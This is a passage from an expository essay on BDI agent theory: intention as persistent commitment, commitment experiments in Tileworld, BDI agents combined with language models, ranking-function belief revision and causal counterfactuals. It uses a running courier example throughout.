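In most BDI programs, means-end reasoning is much simpler than in Bratman's theory. As Agiollo and Omicini explain, the programmer usually writes the plans beforehand, and the agent only selects among them. This makes the agent fast and fairly predictable. But if the ferry company cancels the sailing and nobody has written a plan for rowing, the courier is stuck, even if a person with its beliefs about boats, oars and the width of the channel could easily work out what to do.

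### Intention as a goal that persists

A designer needs an exact definition of intention to prove anything about how such an agent will behave. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines it in terms of beliefs, goals and the order of events. Cohen and Levesque wanted their definition to have seven properties, most of them familiar from Bratman. A 1994 summary called *Cohen and Levesque* lists them. For instance, agents should try again when an attempt fails, and they shouldn't have to intend all the side effects they expect.

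The central notion is a persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reproduce the definition, which has three parts. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

- it has chosen that *p* will be true later;
- it believes that *p* is not true now;
- it will not give up this choice before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

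In the logic's notation, this is CHOOSE(LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*), ¬CHOOSE(LATER *p*)), where □ means "always" and BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means that *a* comes true before *b* does. If the courier has a persistent goal that the clinic have the medicine, it can drop the goal when a helicopter delivers the box or when it comes to believe that the clinic will never get the medicine, but not merely because it has lost interest.

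Cohen and Levesque call agents like this fanatical. They also define a more relaxed commitment that depends on a reason. The courier may want the clinic to have the medicine only because the clinic ordered it. In that case, the courier can also drop the goal if it comes to believe that the clinic has cancelled the order.

An intention to *do* something is a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If a lorry rolled into the courier and pushed it onto the ferry, the courier would be on board but wouldn't have carried out its intention to board.

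This definition is closer to the reductionists' view than to Bratman's, since it contains only beliefs, goals and a condition on how they change. The condition does what Bratman wanted stability to do, so Cohen and Levesque show that a reduction of intention can at least include stability. But they stipulate the condition without explaining what in the agent's desires would make it keep to its choice.

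Creel and colleagues try to answer three objections that Munindar Singh published in 1992. The first concerns a theorem that links persistent goals to results. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. Suppose the courier never comes to believe that delivery is impossible, and believes the medicine has arrived only if it has. The courier must eventually drop its goal, and it can do so only when it correctly believes the medicine has arrived. The theory therefore implies that the medicine will arrive, even if the courier spends the whole time in the car park. Creel and colleagues respond by adding an assumption that agents don't put off acting forever.

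Singh's second objection is that, under the theory, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. If the courier has just knocked on the clinic door, it believes that it has just knocked, so it can't have a persistent goal of having just knocked. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for the sake of their results, and that the results differ. A lumberjack who swings his axe again intends to deepen the cut.

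The third objection is that the theory requires an agent with two intentions to know beforehand how it will fit their steps together. Unless the agent believes it is about to carry out the entire sequence, it can't fulfil the intention even if every step gets done. This is a serious problem for a theory inspired by Bratman, because people form partial plans so that they can leave such details until later. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to bring something about, from a strong one, which also requires the agent to believe it has a course of action that will do so now. The courier can have two weak intentions, to deliver the medicine and to drop off the second parcel, while leaving the order of stops open.

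### Branching futures and side effects

Cohen and Levesque treat a possible world as a single line of events, and they require that every world an agent chooses be one it believes possible. This causes trouble with side effects. Suppose a patient wants a tooth filled and is sure that it will hurt. Pain occurs in every world she believes possible, so it occurs in every world she chooses. Cohen and Levesque can still say that she isn't *committed* to the pain. If she hears about a better anaesthetic, she can stop choosing to be in pain without first suffering it or concluding that she never will.

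Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, then at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, thought that this answer depended too much on what the patient might later believe. If she is certain to go on believing that fillings hurt, the definition implies that she intends the pain. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they wanted a logic in which she doesn't intend the pain, however firmly she expects it. They also wanted to treat intention as a basic attitude, as Bratman did, instead of defining it in terms of beliefs and goals.

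In their logic a possible world is a tree whose branches are the actions the agent could choose at each point. An agent that is unsure about the facts has several trees. A courier that doesn't know whether the ferry is running has one tree in which the ferry sails and another in which it doesn't, and each tree has a branch for driving to the quay and a branch for driving to the bridge. We represent the courier's goals by cutting off the branches it doesn't want to follow, and its intentions by cutting the trees down further, to the courses of action it has committed itself to. An agent believes whatever is true in all its belief trees and intends whatever is true in all its intention trees.

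Every belief tree must have a cut-down version among the goal trees, and every goal tree must have one among the intention trees. But Rao and Georgeff also allow extra goal trees and intention trees that don't match anything the agent believes possible. The patient can therefore have an intention tree in which the dentist fills her tooth and it doesn't hurt. Because of this one tree, she doesn't intend the pain, even if she will always believe that fillings hurt.

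This gives the right result for the patient, but it gives the same result for necessary means. Rao and Georgeff prove that an agent can intend one thing and believe that it will always bring another with it without intending the other, whether or not the other is a side effect. So their logic also permits the incoherent courier in the car park, who intends to arrive by noon and believes that arriving by noon always involves boarding the ferry, but doesn't intend to board. Bratman's requirement covers only means that won't come about unless the agent intends them, but none of Rao and Georgeff's basic axioms uses this restriction.

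The logic also attributes too many intentions to agents. It implies that an agent intends every logical truth, so the courier intends that the ferry either sail or not sail. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this is a version of a problem with most possible-worlds logics of belief. Creel and colleagues likewise say that some of the side-effect problem remains in both the original and the repaired versions of Cohen and Levesque's theory.

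Treating intention as basic let Rao and Georgeff describe several kinds of commitment in the same language. A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only while it still has the corresponding goal. If the clinic cancels its order while the ferry is still running, a single-minded courier delivers the medicine anyway, but an open-minded one can turn back. Agents can also mix these strategies, and Rao and Georgeff were particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends but single-minded about means.

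Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it follows for much the same reason as the result Singh objected to. They assume that agents eventually drop every intention, and a blindly committed agent drops one only when it believes it has succeeded. As they point out, the theorem holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then prove a better theorem, that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only actions it intends and keeps its relevant beliefs as it performs them. The paper covers how agents keep intentions and leaves reconsideration for later work, so even this agent has no procedure for deciding when to reconsider.

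### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Marc Ringuette had already created a simulation for studying reconsideration by experiment. In Tileworld, introduced in 1990, an agent moves tiles around a grid, puts them into holes to score points, and avoids obstacles. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear at rates that the researcher sets. An agent that has decided to fill one hole may therefore see a more valuable one appear, or see its own hole disappear before it gets there.

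In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that committing to plans could work well, but that performance also depended on how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew, and how likely its actions were to have their intended effects.

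Pollack repeated the comparison a few years later in a richer version, described in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and an agent earned more for matching them. It could carry several tiles at once, but this used more fuel, so it had to visit a filling station sooner. These changes gave the agent more to deliberate about. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination, or 7,854 runs in total. Each run lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the agent needs to move one unit of distance.

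The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change. For some of these comparisons, the table gives the *t* statistic, which is the difference between the two averages relative to the random variation in the scores. With this many runs, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change (1 = slowest, 60 = fastest) | *t* for the advantage of commitment |
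|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 0.7 |

The advantage also grew, peaked and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. When little changes, the agent has few new options to filter and plenty of time to think about them, so filtering hardly helps. As changes become more frequent, an agent that keeps stopping to think loses more. But missed opportunities also do more harm in a fast-changing world, because the agent completes few of its possible tasks and each success matters more. At the highest speed, both agents scored so badly that there was little difference to detect.

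These results partly support the 1988 design. The difference between the two agents was, in Pollack's words, "not enormous", and beyond a certain level more commitment brought no further gain. The least committed agent interrupted itself at every change it noticed, which few people do. So the experiment is better evidence against constant reconsideration than for extreme boldness. The rates of change are also specific to Tileworld. The best override for a real courier depends on how much the roads change while it is thinking, so it might be different if the same courier had a faster processor.

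Researchers later looked for ways to let agents adjust their own level of commitment, as Bratman and colleagues had suggested in 1988. An agent that notices it is deliberating fruitlessly could make its override harder to trigger, and one that notices it is missing opportunities could make it easier. Ideally, an agent would deliberate when, and only when, doing so would change its intentions for the better, but it is hard to find a test for this that takes less effort than the deliberation it is meant to save. One later proposal is to reconsider whenever a conflicting option looks valuable enough by a measure the agent can check with almost no effort, such as the number of minutes saved in the courier's case.

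### Joining BDI agents to language models

The formal work and the engineering were never fully integrated. In *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017) name the theories of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff as the most influential logics in the field, but they think that fundamental problems remain. They argue that research on intention needs closer connections with automated planning and with the study of how agents revise their beliefs. When the bridge closes, the courier needs belief revision to work out what else is no longer true and planning to find another way across.

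Machine learning offers a different way to fill these gaps. Agiollo and Omicini's survey sorts recent systems by whether a learned model takes over forming beliefs, generating desires, handling intentions or choosing actions in the BDI cycle. A vision model might turn camera images into the belief that the barrier is down. A language model might write the missing recipe for rowing to the island, so that the courier no longer depends on what a programmer anticipated. This would restore some of the means-end reasoning that hand-written libraries had replaced. But a long-claimed advantage of BDI agents is that engineers can verify them, and nobody can inspect a recipe in advance if a model writes it while the agent is running.

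Many language-model agents have no explicit BDI structure. Agiollo and Omicini endorse a complaint by Alessandro Ricci and colleagues, who call this trend "eliminativism" because developers treat notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary. Agiollo and Omicini accept that these agents perform remarkably well, but they think people will find it harder to design complex systems properly without such notions, especially systems of many agents. An eliminativist can answer that an agent might learn to stick to its plans without a separate store labelled "intentions", much as reductionists think people do. The success of language-model agents doesn't show whether they have learned this, since an agent can do well either by sticking to good plans or by replanning from scratch very quickly.

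The survey also describes some of these agents in BDI terms even when their designers didn't. If an agent keeps a written description of its surroundings and uses it to decide what to do, Agiollo and Omicini count the description as a set of beliefs. That seems reasonable, but intentions need more care. A language-model courier that writes "take the ferry" in its notes has written a plan, but it has an intention in Bratman's sense only if the note then leads it to look for ways to carry out the plan, rule out conflicting options and treat the decision as settled.

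Zuppiroli and colleagues wrote a formal vocabulary for mental states and the relations between them. It lets a user ask which beliefs led to a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and when the intention began and ended. In one set of experiments, they gave the vocabulary to language models to see whether it helped them detect logical inconsistencies and describe mental states coherently. In another, they connected it to a running BDI platform. The first set concerns how well a model reasons about intentions, and a model could do this perfectly yet abandon its own plans as soon as it was distracted.

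To find out whether an agent holds stable intentions, an experimenter would have to watch what it does after it makes a choice. Bratman's examples suggest giving an agent that intends to reach the clinic by noon two equally good routes, letting it pick one, and seeing whether it compares them again at the junction. The experimenter could then offer a route that is a minute faster, which the agent should ignore, and one that is an hour faster, which it should consider. The last test would be to close the road it chose. An agent that plans as Bratman describes will look for another way to reach the clinic by noon, rather than persist with the closed road or forget about the clinic. Since a language model can respond differently each time, the experimenter would need many runs. Deleting the agent's written plan in some of them would also help, because if its behaviour stayed the same, the written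 plan wasn't guiding it.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, also assesses intention from an agent's behaviour, but for agents that make decisions under known probabilities rather than for language models. His thesis defines a measure of agency and an "intention quotient", and uses them to judge after an accident whether an autonomous system caused the harm intentionally. The analysis covers counterfactual variations as well as what actually happened. The counterfactuals matter because a single record of events can fit two different intentions. For instance, Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber might fly the same course and drop the same bombs, and differ only in what they would have done if the school had been empty.

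## How should an agent's beliefs change when its assumptions fail?

When the radio reports that the wind has closed the bridge, a BDI courier agent has to revise its beliefs before it can look for another route. The control loop only requires that its new beliefs don't conflict with the report. It doesn't specify whether the courier should also give up other beliefs, such as the belief that it will arrive by noon.

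Before anything goes wrong, a planner often needs to know what it should believe if an assumption fails. Suppose the courier believes that the bridge is open and that its parcel of medicine will arrive by noon. It also believes that if the bridge is closed, the parcel will be late, because the ferry is usually full. This conditional belief gives the courier grounds to reserve a space on the ferry before it sets out.

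We couldn't infer the courier's conditional beliefs from a list of everything it believes. Another courier may also believe that the bridge is open and that its parcel will arrive by noon, but expect to be on time even if the bridge is closed because it has already reserved a space. A conditional belief also differs from a belief in an "either-or" statement. The first courier believes that the bridge is open, so it should also believe that either the bridge is open or the parcel will arrive by noon. Yet it expects the parcel to be late if the bridge is closed.

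### Revising beliefs more than once

The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an agent by its set of beliefs and their entrenchment, an ordering of how reluctant the agent is to give each one up. If new information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and draws the logical consequences. If they conflict, the agent must give up some old belief, but logic alone doesn't determine which one. According to AGM, an agent that learns A keeps only the beliefs that are more entrenched than not-A, adds A, and draws the consequences.

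AGM works well for a single revision. In an example from Huber's *Ranking Theory*, Sophia believes that Tuesday will be rainy and Wednesday sunny, and she also believes that forecasters never make mistakes. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days, and she gives up her belief about Wednesday because it is the least entrenched. But Tuesday turns out to be sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts aren't always right, and AGM doesn't determine which she should conclude. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains, an AGM revision starts with beliefs and an entrenchment ordering but produces only new beliefs. After Monday's revision, Sophia therefore has no new ordering to use on Tuesday.

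In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further rules for revising the ordering too. For instance, learning that it is raining shouldn't change which of two rainy possibilities Sophia finds more plausible. However, many conflicting methods satisfy their rules. An ordering also leaves out how much one belief supports another. Huber gives the example of a football fan who believes that his team will win and then learns that the captain is unfit. The news should weaken his belief, but he needn't give it up. Huber argues that we need numbers to keep track of such changes over many revisions.

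### Grades of disbelief

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking functions in 1988 to supply these numbers. A ranking function R gives every proposition a grade of disbelief, which is 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinity. We can think of a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. W contains all the possibilities, and ∅, the contradiction, contains none. The ranks obey three axioms and a definition:

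- R(W) = 0
- R(∅) = ∞
- R(A ∪ C) = min{R(A), R(C)}
- R(A | C) = R(A ∩ C) − R(C), if R(C) is finite

Under the first two axioms, the agent doesn't disbelieve what must be true and disbelieves a contradiction as firmly as possible. Under the third, it disbelieves "A or C" only as firmly as whichever of A and C it disbelieves less. The definition gives the rank of A supposing that C is true.

An agent disbelieves A if R(A) is above 0, and believes A if R(not-A) is above 0. A rank of 0 for A isn't enough for belief, because not-A may also have rank 0, in which case the agent suspends judgement.

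Let B be "the bridge is open" and T be "the parcel arrives by noon". Suppose the courier's ranks are 0 for B and T, 1 for B and not-T, 2 for not-B and not-T, and 5 for not-B and T. Then:

- R(not-B) = min{2, 5} = 2, so it believes that the bridge is open.
- R(not-T) = min{1, 2} = 1, so it believes that the parcel will arrive by noon.
- R(T | not-B) = 5 − 2 = 3, so it believes that the parcel will be late if the bridge is closed.

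For the courier with a reserved ferry space, we could swap the 2 and the 5. It would have the same beliefs, but it would expect to be on time if the bridge were closed.

Huber (2006), in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, explains what the numbers mean by counting sources of information. He imagines standing on Sunset Boulevard on a Saturday night, disbelieving that Sacramento is the capital of California, and counting how many passers-by have to tell him that it is before he stops disbelieving it. Similarly, a rank of 2 for "the bridge is closed" means that the courier would need two such reports to stop disbelieving it. The sources have to be independent and only just reliable enough to count. Real informants are seldom like this, so Huber prefers to define a rank as the number of such sources it *would* take if they were available.

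### Changing the ranks

Suppose the courier becomes certain that the bridge is closed. It then gives an infinite rank to every possibility in which the bridge is open and subtracts 2 from the ranks of the others, so that the lowest rank is 0 again. This rule is called plain conditionalization.

A radio report rarely justifies certainty. Suppose instead that the courier comes to believe with strength 1 that the bridge is closed, so that the new rank of B is 1. Under Spohn's more general rule, the new rank of any proposition A is min{R(A | not-B) + 0, R(A | B) + 1}. The results of both updates are:

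| Possibility | Before | Certain of closure | Believes closure with strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open, parcel on time | 0 | ∞ | 1 |
| Bridge open, parcel late | 1 | ∞ | 2 |
| Bridge closed, parcel late | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge closed, parcel on time | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Either way, the courier now believes that the bridge is closed and that the parcel will be late. Whether it was certain matters if the radio later reports that the bridge is open. If it wasn't certain, it can come to believe with strength 2 that the bridge is open, and its ranks return to 0, 1, 2 and 5. If it was certain, it can't change its mind, because under Spohn's rule an infinite rank never changes. The courier should therefore seldom be certain of what it hears on the radio.

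Both rules preserve the relative ranks among the open-bridge possibilities and among the closed-bridge possibilities. The report is only about the bridge, so it doesn't affect what the courier believes on the supposition that the bridge is open, or that it is closed. Sophia can use the same method twice. With the ranks Huber gives her, she concludes on Tuesday that she heard the forecast correctly but that forecasts can be wrong, and she goes back to believing that Wednesday will be sunny.

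Some critics object that with Spohn's rule the order of the evidence matters. If the courier first shifts to "closed, strength 1" and then to "open, strength 2", it ends up believing that the bridge is open. If it makes the shifts in the opposite order, it ends up believing that the bridge is closed. Huber replies in *Belief and Degrees of Belief* that these numbers describe where the courier ends up, not how strong each piece of evidence was. Prakash Shenoy's 1991 rule uses the strength of the evidence instead. Suppose the courier hears from three independent drivers, each minimally reliable, that the bridge is closed. Each report adds 1 to both open-bridge ranks, and the courier then lowers all four ranks equally until the smallest is 0:

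| Reports heard | Open, on time | Open, late | Closed, late | Closed, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

After two reports, the courier has no view about the bridge, as the original rank of 2 implies. After three, it believes that the bridge is closed. Under this rule, the order of the reports doesn't matter. More reliable sources get larger numbers. Huber (2014) points out in *Belief Revision II* that hearing a forecast of rain, hearing about the rain from a trusted friend and seeing it should affect Sophia's other beliefs differently.

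AGM and ranking theory also require, more controversially, that an agent keep all its beliefs when it learns something compatible with them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's counterexample, Sophia believes that Alice or Bob owns a certain Ford, mainly because she saw Alice driving one like it. She has weaker evidence about Bob, whose brother owns a Ford dealership. Alice then says that she was driving a rented car. It seems reasonable for Sophia to stop believing that either of them owns the Ford, but the theories require her to keep that belief and conclude that Bob does.

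A ranking theorist can avoid this by setting a higher threshold for belief. Suppose Sophia assigns rank 0 to Alice owning the Ford, 1 to Bob owning it and 2 to neither of them owning it. Suppose also that she counts as believing something only if its negation has a rank above 1. At first she believes that Alice or Bob owns the Ford. Once she rules out Alice, the ranks of the other two possibilities fall to 0 and 1, so she loses that belief.

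### The consistency argument

Huber defends the ranking axioms with a theorem about an agent whose ranks we measure by counting sources. The ranks obey the axioms if and only if the agent's beliefs are consistent and deductively closed, and would remain so whatever the agent was told. An agent's beliefs are deductively closed if it believes everything that follows from them taken together.

One half of the proof shows that the axioms are sufficient. Suppose the courier believes with strength 2 that the bridge is open and with strength 4 that its van is roadworthy. By the third axiom, "the bridge is closed or the van isn't roadworthy" has rank 2, so the courier disbelieves it and believes that the bridge is open *and* the van is roadworthy. Since W has rank 0, there must be a possibility of rank 0 in which both beliefs are true, so they are consistent. Anything that follows from them can be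 false only if at least one of them is false, so its negation has a rank of at least 2. The courier therefore believes whatever follows from its two beliefs.

The other half shows that the axioms are necessary. If R(W) were above 0, the agent would believe a contradiction. If R(∅) were finite, enough sources asserting a contradiction could make the agent stop disbelieving it, and the agent would then no longer believe what must be true. There are two ways to break the third axiom:

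- *The rank of "A or C" is too low.* Suppose the courier disbelieves "the bridge is closed" and "the ferry is cancelled" to degree 3 each, but "at least one of them is out of service" only to degree 2. Two sources report that at least one is out of service, without saying which. The courier still believes that the bridge is open and that the ferry is running, but it no longer believes that both are in service.
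- *The rank of "A or C" is too high.* Suppose the three ranks are 2, 3 and 4, in the same order. Two sources say that the bridge is closed. They have thereby also said, just as reliably, that at least one is out of service. The courier stops disbelieving that the bridge is closed, but it still disbelieves, to degree 2, that at least one is out of service. It therefore believes that both are in service without believing that the bridge is open.

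Huber proves similar theorems for the update rules. If the agent has only learned something about the bridge but changes the relative ranks of the possibilities in which the bridge is closed, some series of reports would leave it with conditional beliefs that aren't consistent and deductively closed.

Huber models his argument on the Dutch book argument for probabilities. Suppose the courier would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the bridge is open, and the same for a bet that returns a dollar if it is closed. Anyone who sells it both bets makes 20 cents whether the bridge is open or closed. The Dutch book theorem says that an agent is open to a sure loss of this kind if and only if its betting prices break the laws of probability. Huber's argument replaces betting prices with numbers of sources, and the sure loss with a failure of consistency or closure. His argument therefore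 doesn't depend on money, but it shares a weakness with the original, since the courier may never hear the reports that would expose a fault in its ranks, just as it may never be offered both bets.

Huber later extended the argument from consistency and closure to truth. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for having only true beliefs. Whatever follows from truths is also true, so an agent that violates closure by failing to draw the consequences of its true beliefs misses some truths. Consistency and closure together are therefore necessary means to having only true beliefs and as many of them as possible, which Huber calls true and informative beliefs in his 2021 book. The axioms leave the initial ranks open, and Huber fills this gap with his "royal rule", which ties ranks to how remote a possibility objectively is.

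The theory is about ideal agents, which never forget anything and believe every logical truth. A courier would need 1,048,576 ranks to rank every combination of answers to twenty yes-or-no questions. Huber also doubts that inconsistent beliefs are a defect in themselves, and thinks the defect more likely lies in *knowingly* having them. This distinction makes no difference for an ideal agent, which notices every inconsistency, but planners with limited time and memory, like Bratman's, can have inconsistent beliefs without knowing it.

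### Lotteries and prefaces

Closure is more controversial than consistency. Henry Kyburg argued against it in 1961 with what became known as the lottery paradox. Suppose it is rational to believe anything that is at least 99% probable, and that exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it is rational to believe of each one that it will lose. By closure, you should then believe that they will all lose. But you also believe that one will win. Kyburg concluded that we can rationally believe each of several things without believing that they are all true.

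Ranking theory avoids the contradiction by not tying belief to a probability. If Sophia is sure that one ticket will win and treats all the tickets alike, she must give the same rank to each ticket's winning. By the third axiom, that rank must be 0, so she doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose. Lara Buchak's work offers some support for this result. Suppose a bus hits your parked car at night, and you know only that 90% of local buses are blue. Buchak thinks this purely statistical evidence doesn't justify full belief that a blue bus did it, unlike testimony that the bus was blue from a witness who is right 90% of the time. The evidence that a lottery ticket will lose is also purely statistical.

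This is a drawback for planners. If the courier knows only that the ferry will break down on exactly one of its next 1,000 crossings, and treats the crossings alike, the courier can't believe that the ferry will run today. It can still intend to take the ferry, at least on Bratman's view that we can intend to do something without believing we will succeed.

An author who believes every claim in her book but expects it to contain errors is a harder case. If the book makes 200 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is about 13%. Ranks don't add up small doubts like this. If she believes each claim with strength 5, then by the third axiom "at least one claim is false" has a rank of 5, whether the book makes two claims or 200. She therefore has to either believe that the book contains no errors or stop believing some of its claims.

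This case also challenges Huber's step from consistency to truth. The author is already about 87% likely to have at least one false belief. If she adds the belief that her book contains an error, her beliefs become inconsistent, but the new belief is about 87% likely to be true. Huber can reply that the author's end has changed, since someone who wants *only* true beliefs shouldn't add one that guarantees she has a false belief. But most inquirers know they will have some false beliefs, and if they want many true beliefs and few false ones, being inconsistent can serve that end better.

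A defender of closure can blame the lottery paradox on the assumption that high probability is enough for belief. In *Against Belief Closure*, Lissia rejects closure without this assumption, using an example based on Lewis Carroll's barbershop paradox, a puzzle about reasoning with conditionals. A ranking theorist could answer that a conditional belief isn't a belief in a further proposition, so closure doesn't apply to it. The first courier's beliefs about the bridge and the parcel illustrate the difference.

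### Would probabilities be enough?

Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1970 that talk of belief is a relic and that degrees of belief will replace it. Mark Kaplan has challenged defenders of full belief to say what a rational agent would lack if it had only probabilities and values.

One objection to representing beliefs only as probabilities is that degrees of confidence can't be true or false. If the courier is 80% confident that the bridge is open and then finds the barrier down, its confidence was too high, but it wasn't false. Huber's *Essay review of "The Laws of Belief"*, on Spohn's 2012 book, presents ranking theory as a response to two problems: probability theory explains how to keep revising degrees of belief but has no notion of a belief that can be true, while AGM has such a notion but can't handle repeated revision. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, also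 emphasises that ranks represent both what an agent takes to be true and how firmly.

Belief could be defined as a probability of 1 or as a probability above some lower threshold, but both definitions have problems. If belief is a probability of 1, closure holds. But conditionalization, the usual rule for updating, can never lower a probability of 1, so the courier could never stop believing that the bridge is open. The courier should also accept a bet that wins one dollar if the bridge is open and loses a million dollars if it is closed. A lower threshold brings back the lottery paradox.

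Hannes Leitgeb proposes that a rational agent believes whatever has a *stably* high probability, one that would stay high if the agent learned anything it doesn't already disbelieve. This preserves closure, but it can leave an agent with very few beliefs. Suppose a doctor thinks that the chance of her patient living exactly *n* months is 1 in 2ⁿ. She is more than 99.9% confident that he will die within twelve months. But if she believed that he would live at most twelve months and then learned that he had survived to the twelfth, the probability that he would die in that month would be only one half. The same problem arises for any other limit, so on Leitgeb's view she can't believe any upper limit on how long he will live.

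Gilbert Harman thinks that people have few explicit degrees of belief and that reasoning with them would be too hard. He suggests that one belief is stronger than another if it would be harder to give up, which is close to how Huber measures ranks. Julia Staffel's marble example shows that a belief that is harder to give up isn't always held with more confidence. Suppose you will draw two million marbles from a jar. If 19 of the first 20 are black, you might be 95% confident that the last will be black. If 900,000 of the first million are black, you might be only 90% confident, but it would take far more evidence to change your mind.

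Ranks are also better than probabilities at representing the absence of any opinion. An agent that gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6 is committed to thinking that a result above one is five times as likely as a one. An agent that gives every possible result rank 0 has no such commitment.

But a planner also has to compare risks. Suppose the bridge gives the courier a 90% chance of arriving by noon and the ferry gives it a 70% chance. If arriving on time is worth $100, the bridge is worth up to $20 more than the ferry. A courier that knew only which route it believed in more firmly couldn't work this out. Huber allows that decision-making may be an exception to his claim that ranks can do whatever probabilities can, though he points to a decision theory for ranks that Phan Giang and Shenoy published in 2000. A courier might instead use ranks to settle what its plan can take for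 granted, and probabilities to compare the remaining routes. It would then need a rule to keep its ranks and probabilities consistent, and the lottery paradox makes such a rule hard to find.

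## How can an agent know what would happen if it acted differently?

Whether the courier compares its routes by ranks or by probabilities, it needs beliefs about acts it may never perform. If it has no belief about how the ferry crossing would go, it can't count the ferry as a means.

### What makes an act a means

A means doesn't have to be necessary for its end. By the definition in *Ends to Means*, even the rowing boat is a means, because using it makes the end more probable than the agent's worst option would. But "makes the end more probable" can mean two things.

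Suppose the courier washes its windscreen at the depot only when it has time to spare. It has arrived by noon on 95% of the mornings when it washed the windscreen and on 70% of the others. If we learned that it had washed the windscreen today, we would be more confident that it will arrive by noon. But washing is only a sign of arriving on time, not a means to it, because it takes five minutes and doesn't make the van any faster. If the courier were already late, washing would make it later.

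The counterfactual "if I did M, E would result" handles this case well, because it isn't true that a late courier would arrive by noon if it washed the windscreen. By itself, though, the test is too strict to count rowing as a means, because we can say only that a courier that rowed would have a 2% *chance* of arriving by noon. The test is also too lenient, because it counts taking the ferry as a means even when a helicopter will bring the medicine at eleven whatever the courier does. The clinic would have the medicine by noon if the courier took the ferry, but the crossing would contribute nothing.

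To exclude the helicopter case, we need a second counterfactual about what would happen otherwise. Huber uses such a pair in his coffee example, where he claims that he would have been tired at noon without coffee and would not have been tired with it. For the courier, "otherwise" has to mean a particular alternative, such as staying in the depot. If it only meant not taking the ferry, the courier might take the bridge instead and arrive just as early. The best account therefore seems to combine the two ideas, so that an act is a means if the end *would* be more likely if the agent performed it than if the agent took its worst option.

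### Learning and supposing

The courier's beliefs about what would happen can differ from what it would conclude if it learned something new. Suppose the courier knows the medicine is at the clinic and believes that its colleague Ben took it there. If it learned that Ben hadn't, it would conclude that somebody else had, since the medicine is there. But it can also believe nobody would have taken the medicine if Ben hadn't, because Ben was the only driver on duty. The case follows a well-known example about whether someone else shot Kennedy if Oswald didn't, and whether someone else would have if Oswald hadn't.

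The philosopher and decision theorist Richard Bradley distinguishes supposing that something is true as a matter of fact from supposing that it were true, contrary to fact. In the first case, we keep our evidence and look for the best explanation of it. In the second, we may have to set some of that evidence aside. For example, the medicine's presence at the clinic is evidence that somebody delivered it, but we set that evidence aside when we suppose that Ben had not acted, because the medicine wouldn't have been there without him.

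Someone choosing an act needs the second kind of supposition, but even this can go wrong. We might say, "If the courier had washed its windscreen, it would have had time to spare, so it would have arrived by noon." This is a natural use of a counterfactual, but it isn't a good reason to wash the windscreen. Philosophers call such reasoning backtracking. In *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann describe it as reasoning from effects to causes, and contrast it with supposing an intervention, which changes one thing and leaves alone everything that thing doesn't affect. If we suppose an intervention that cleans the windscreen, the courier has five minutes less to spare than before.

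Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, calls a counterfactual causal if, when evaluating it, we hold fixed whatever isn't causally influenced by what its "if" clause describes. A planner needs this kind of counterfactual because its choice can influence when it arrives but not how much time it had when it got up.

Holding the past fixed is harder than it looks. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the initial state of the universe settles everything that follows, including the courier's choice of the bridge. If the courier had chosen the ferry, it seems that either the initial state would have been different or something would have broken the laws. But neither the initial state nor whether the laws hold seems to depend on the courier's choice. Gallow points out that standard theories have to accept one of these consequences, and that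 either causes trouble for causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. His own theory avoids both consequences.

Huber (2026), in *Causality, Counterfactuals, and Belief*, treats causal and backtracking counterfactuals within a single theory. In a 2023 draft of the book, he explains that both have the same kind of truth condition and hold the causal structure fixed, but causal counterfactuals also hold fixed whatever lies causally upstream of the "if" clause. For example, both kinds hold fixed that spare time leads to a clean windscreen, not the reverse, but only the causal kind also holds fixed how late the courier actually is. The two can therefore contradict each other without either being false on its own reading.

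### Closest worlds and most normal worlds

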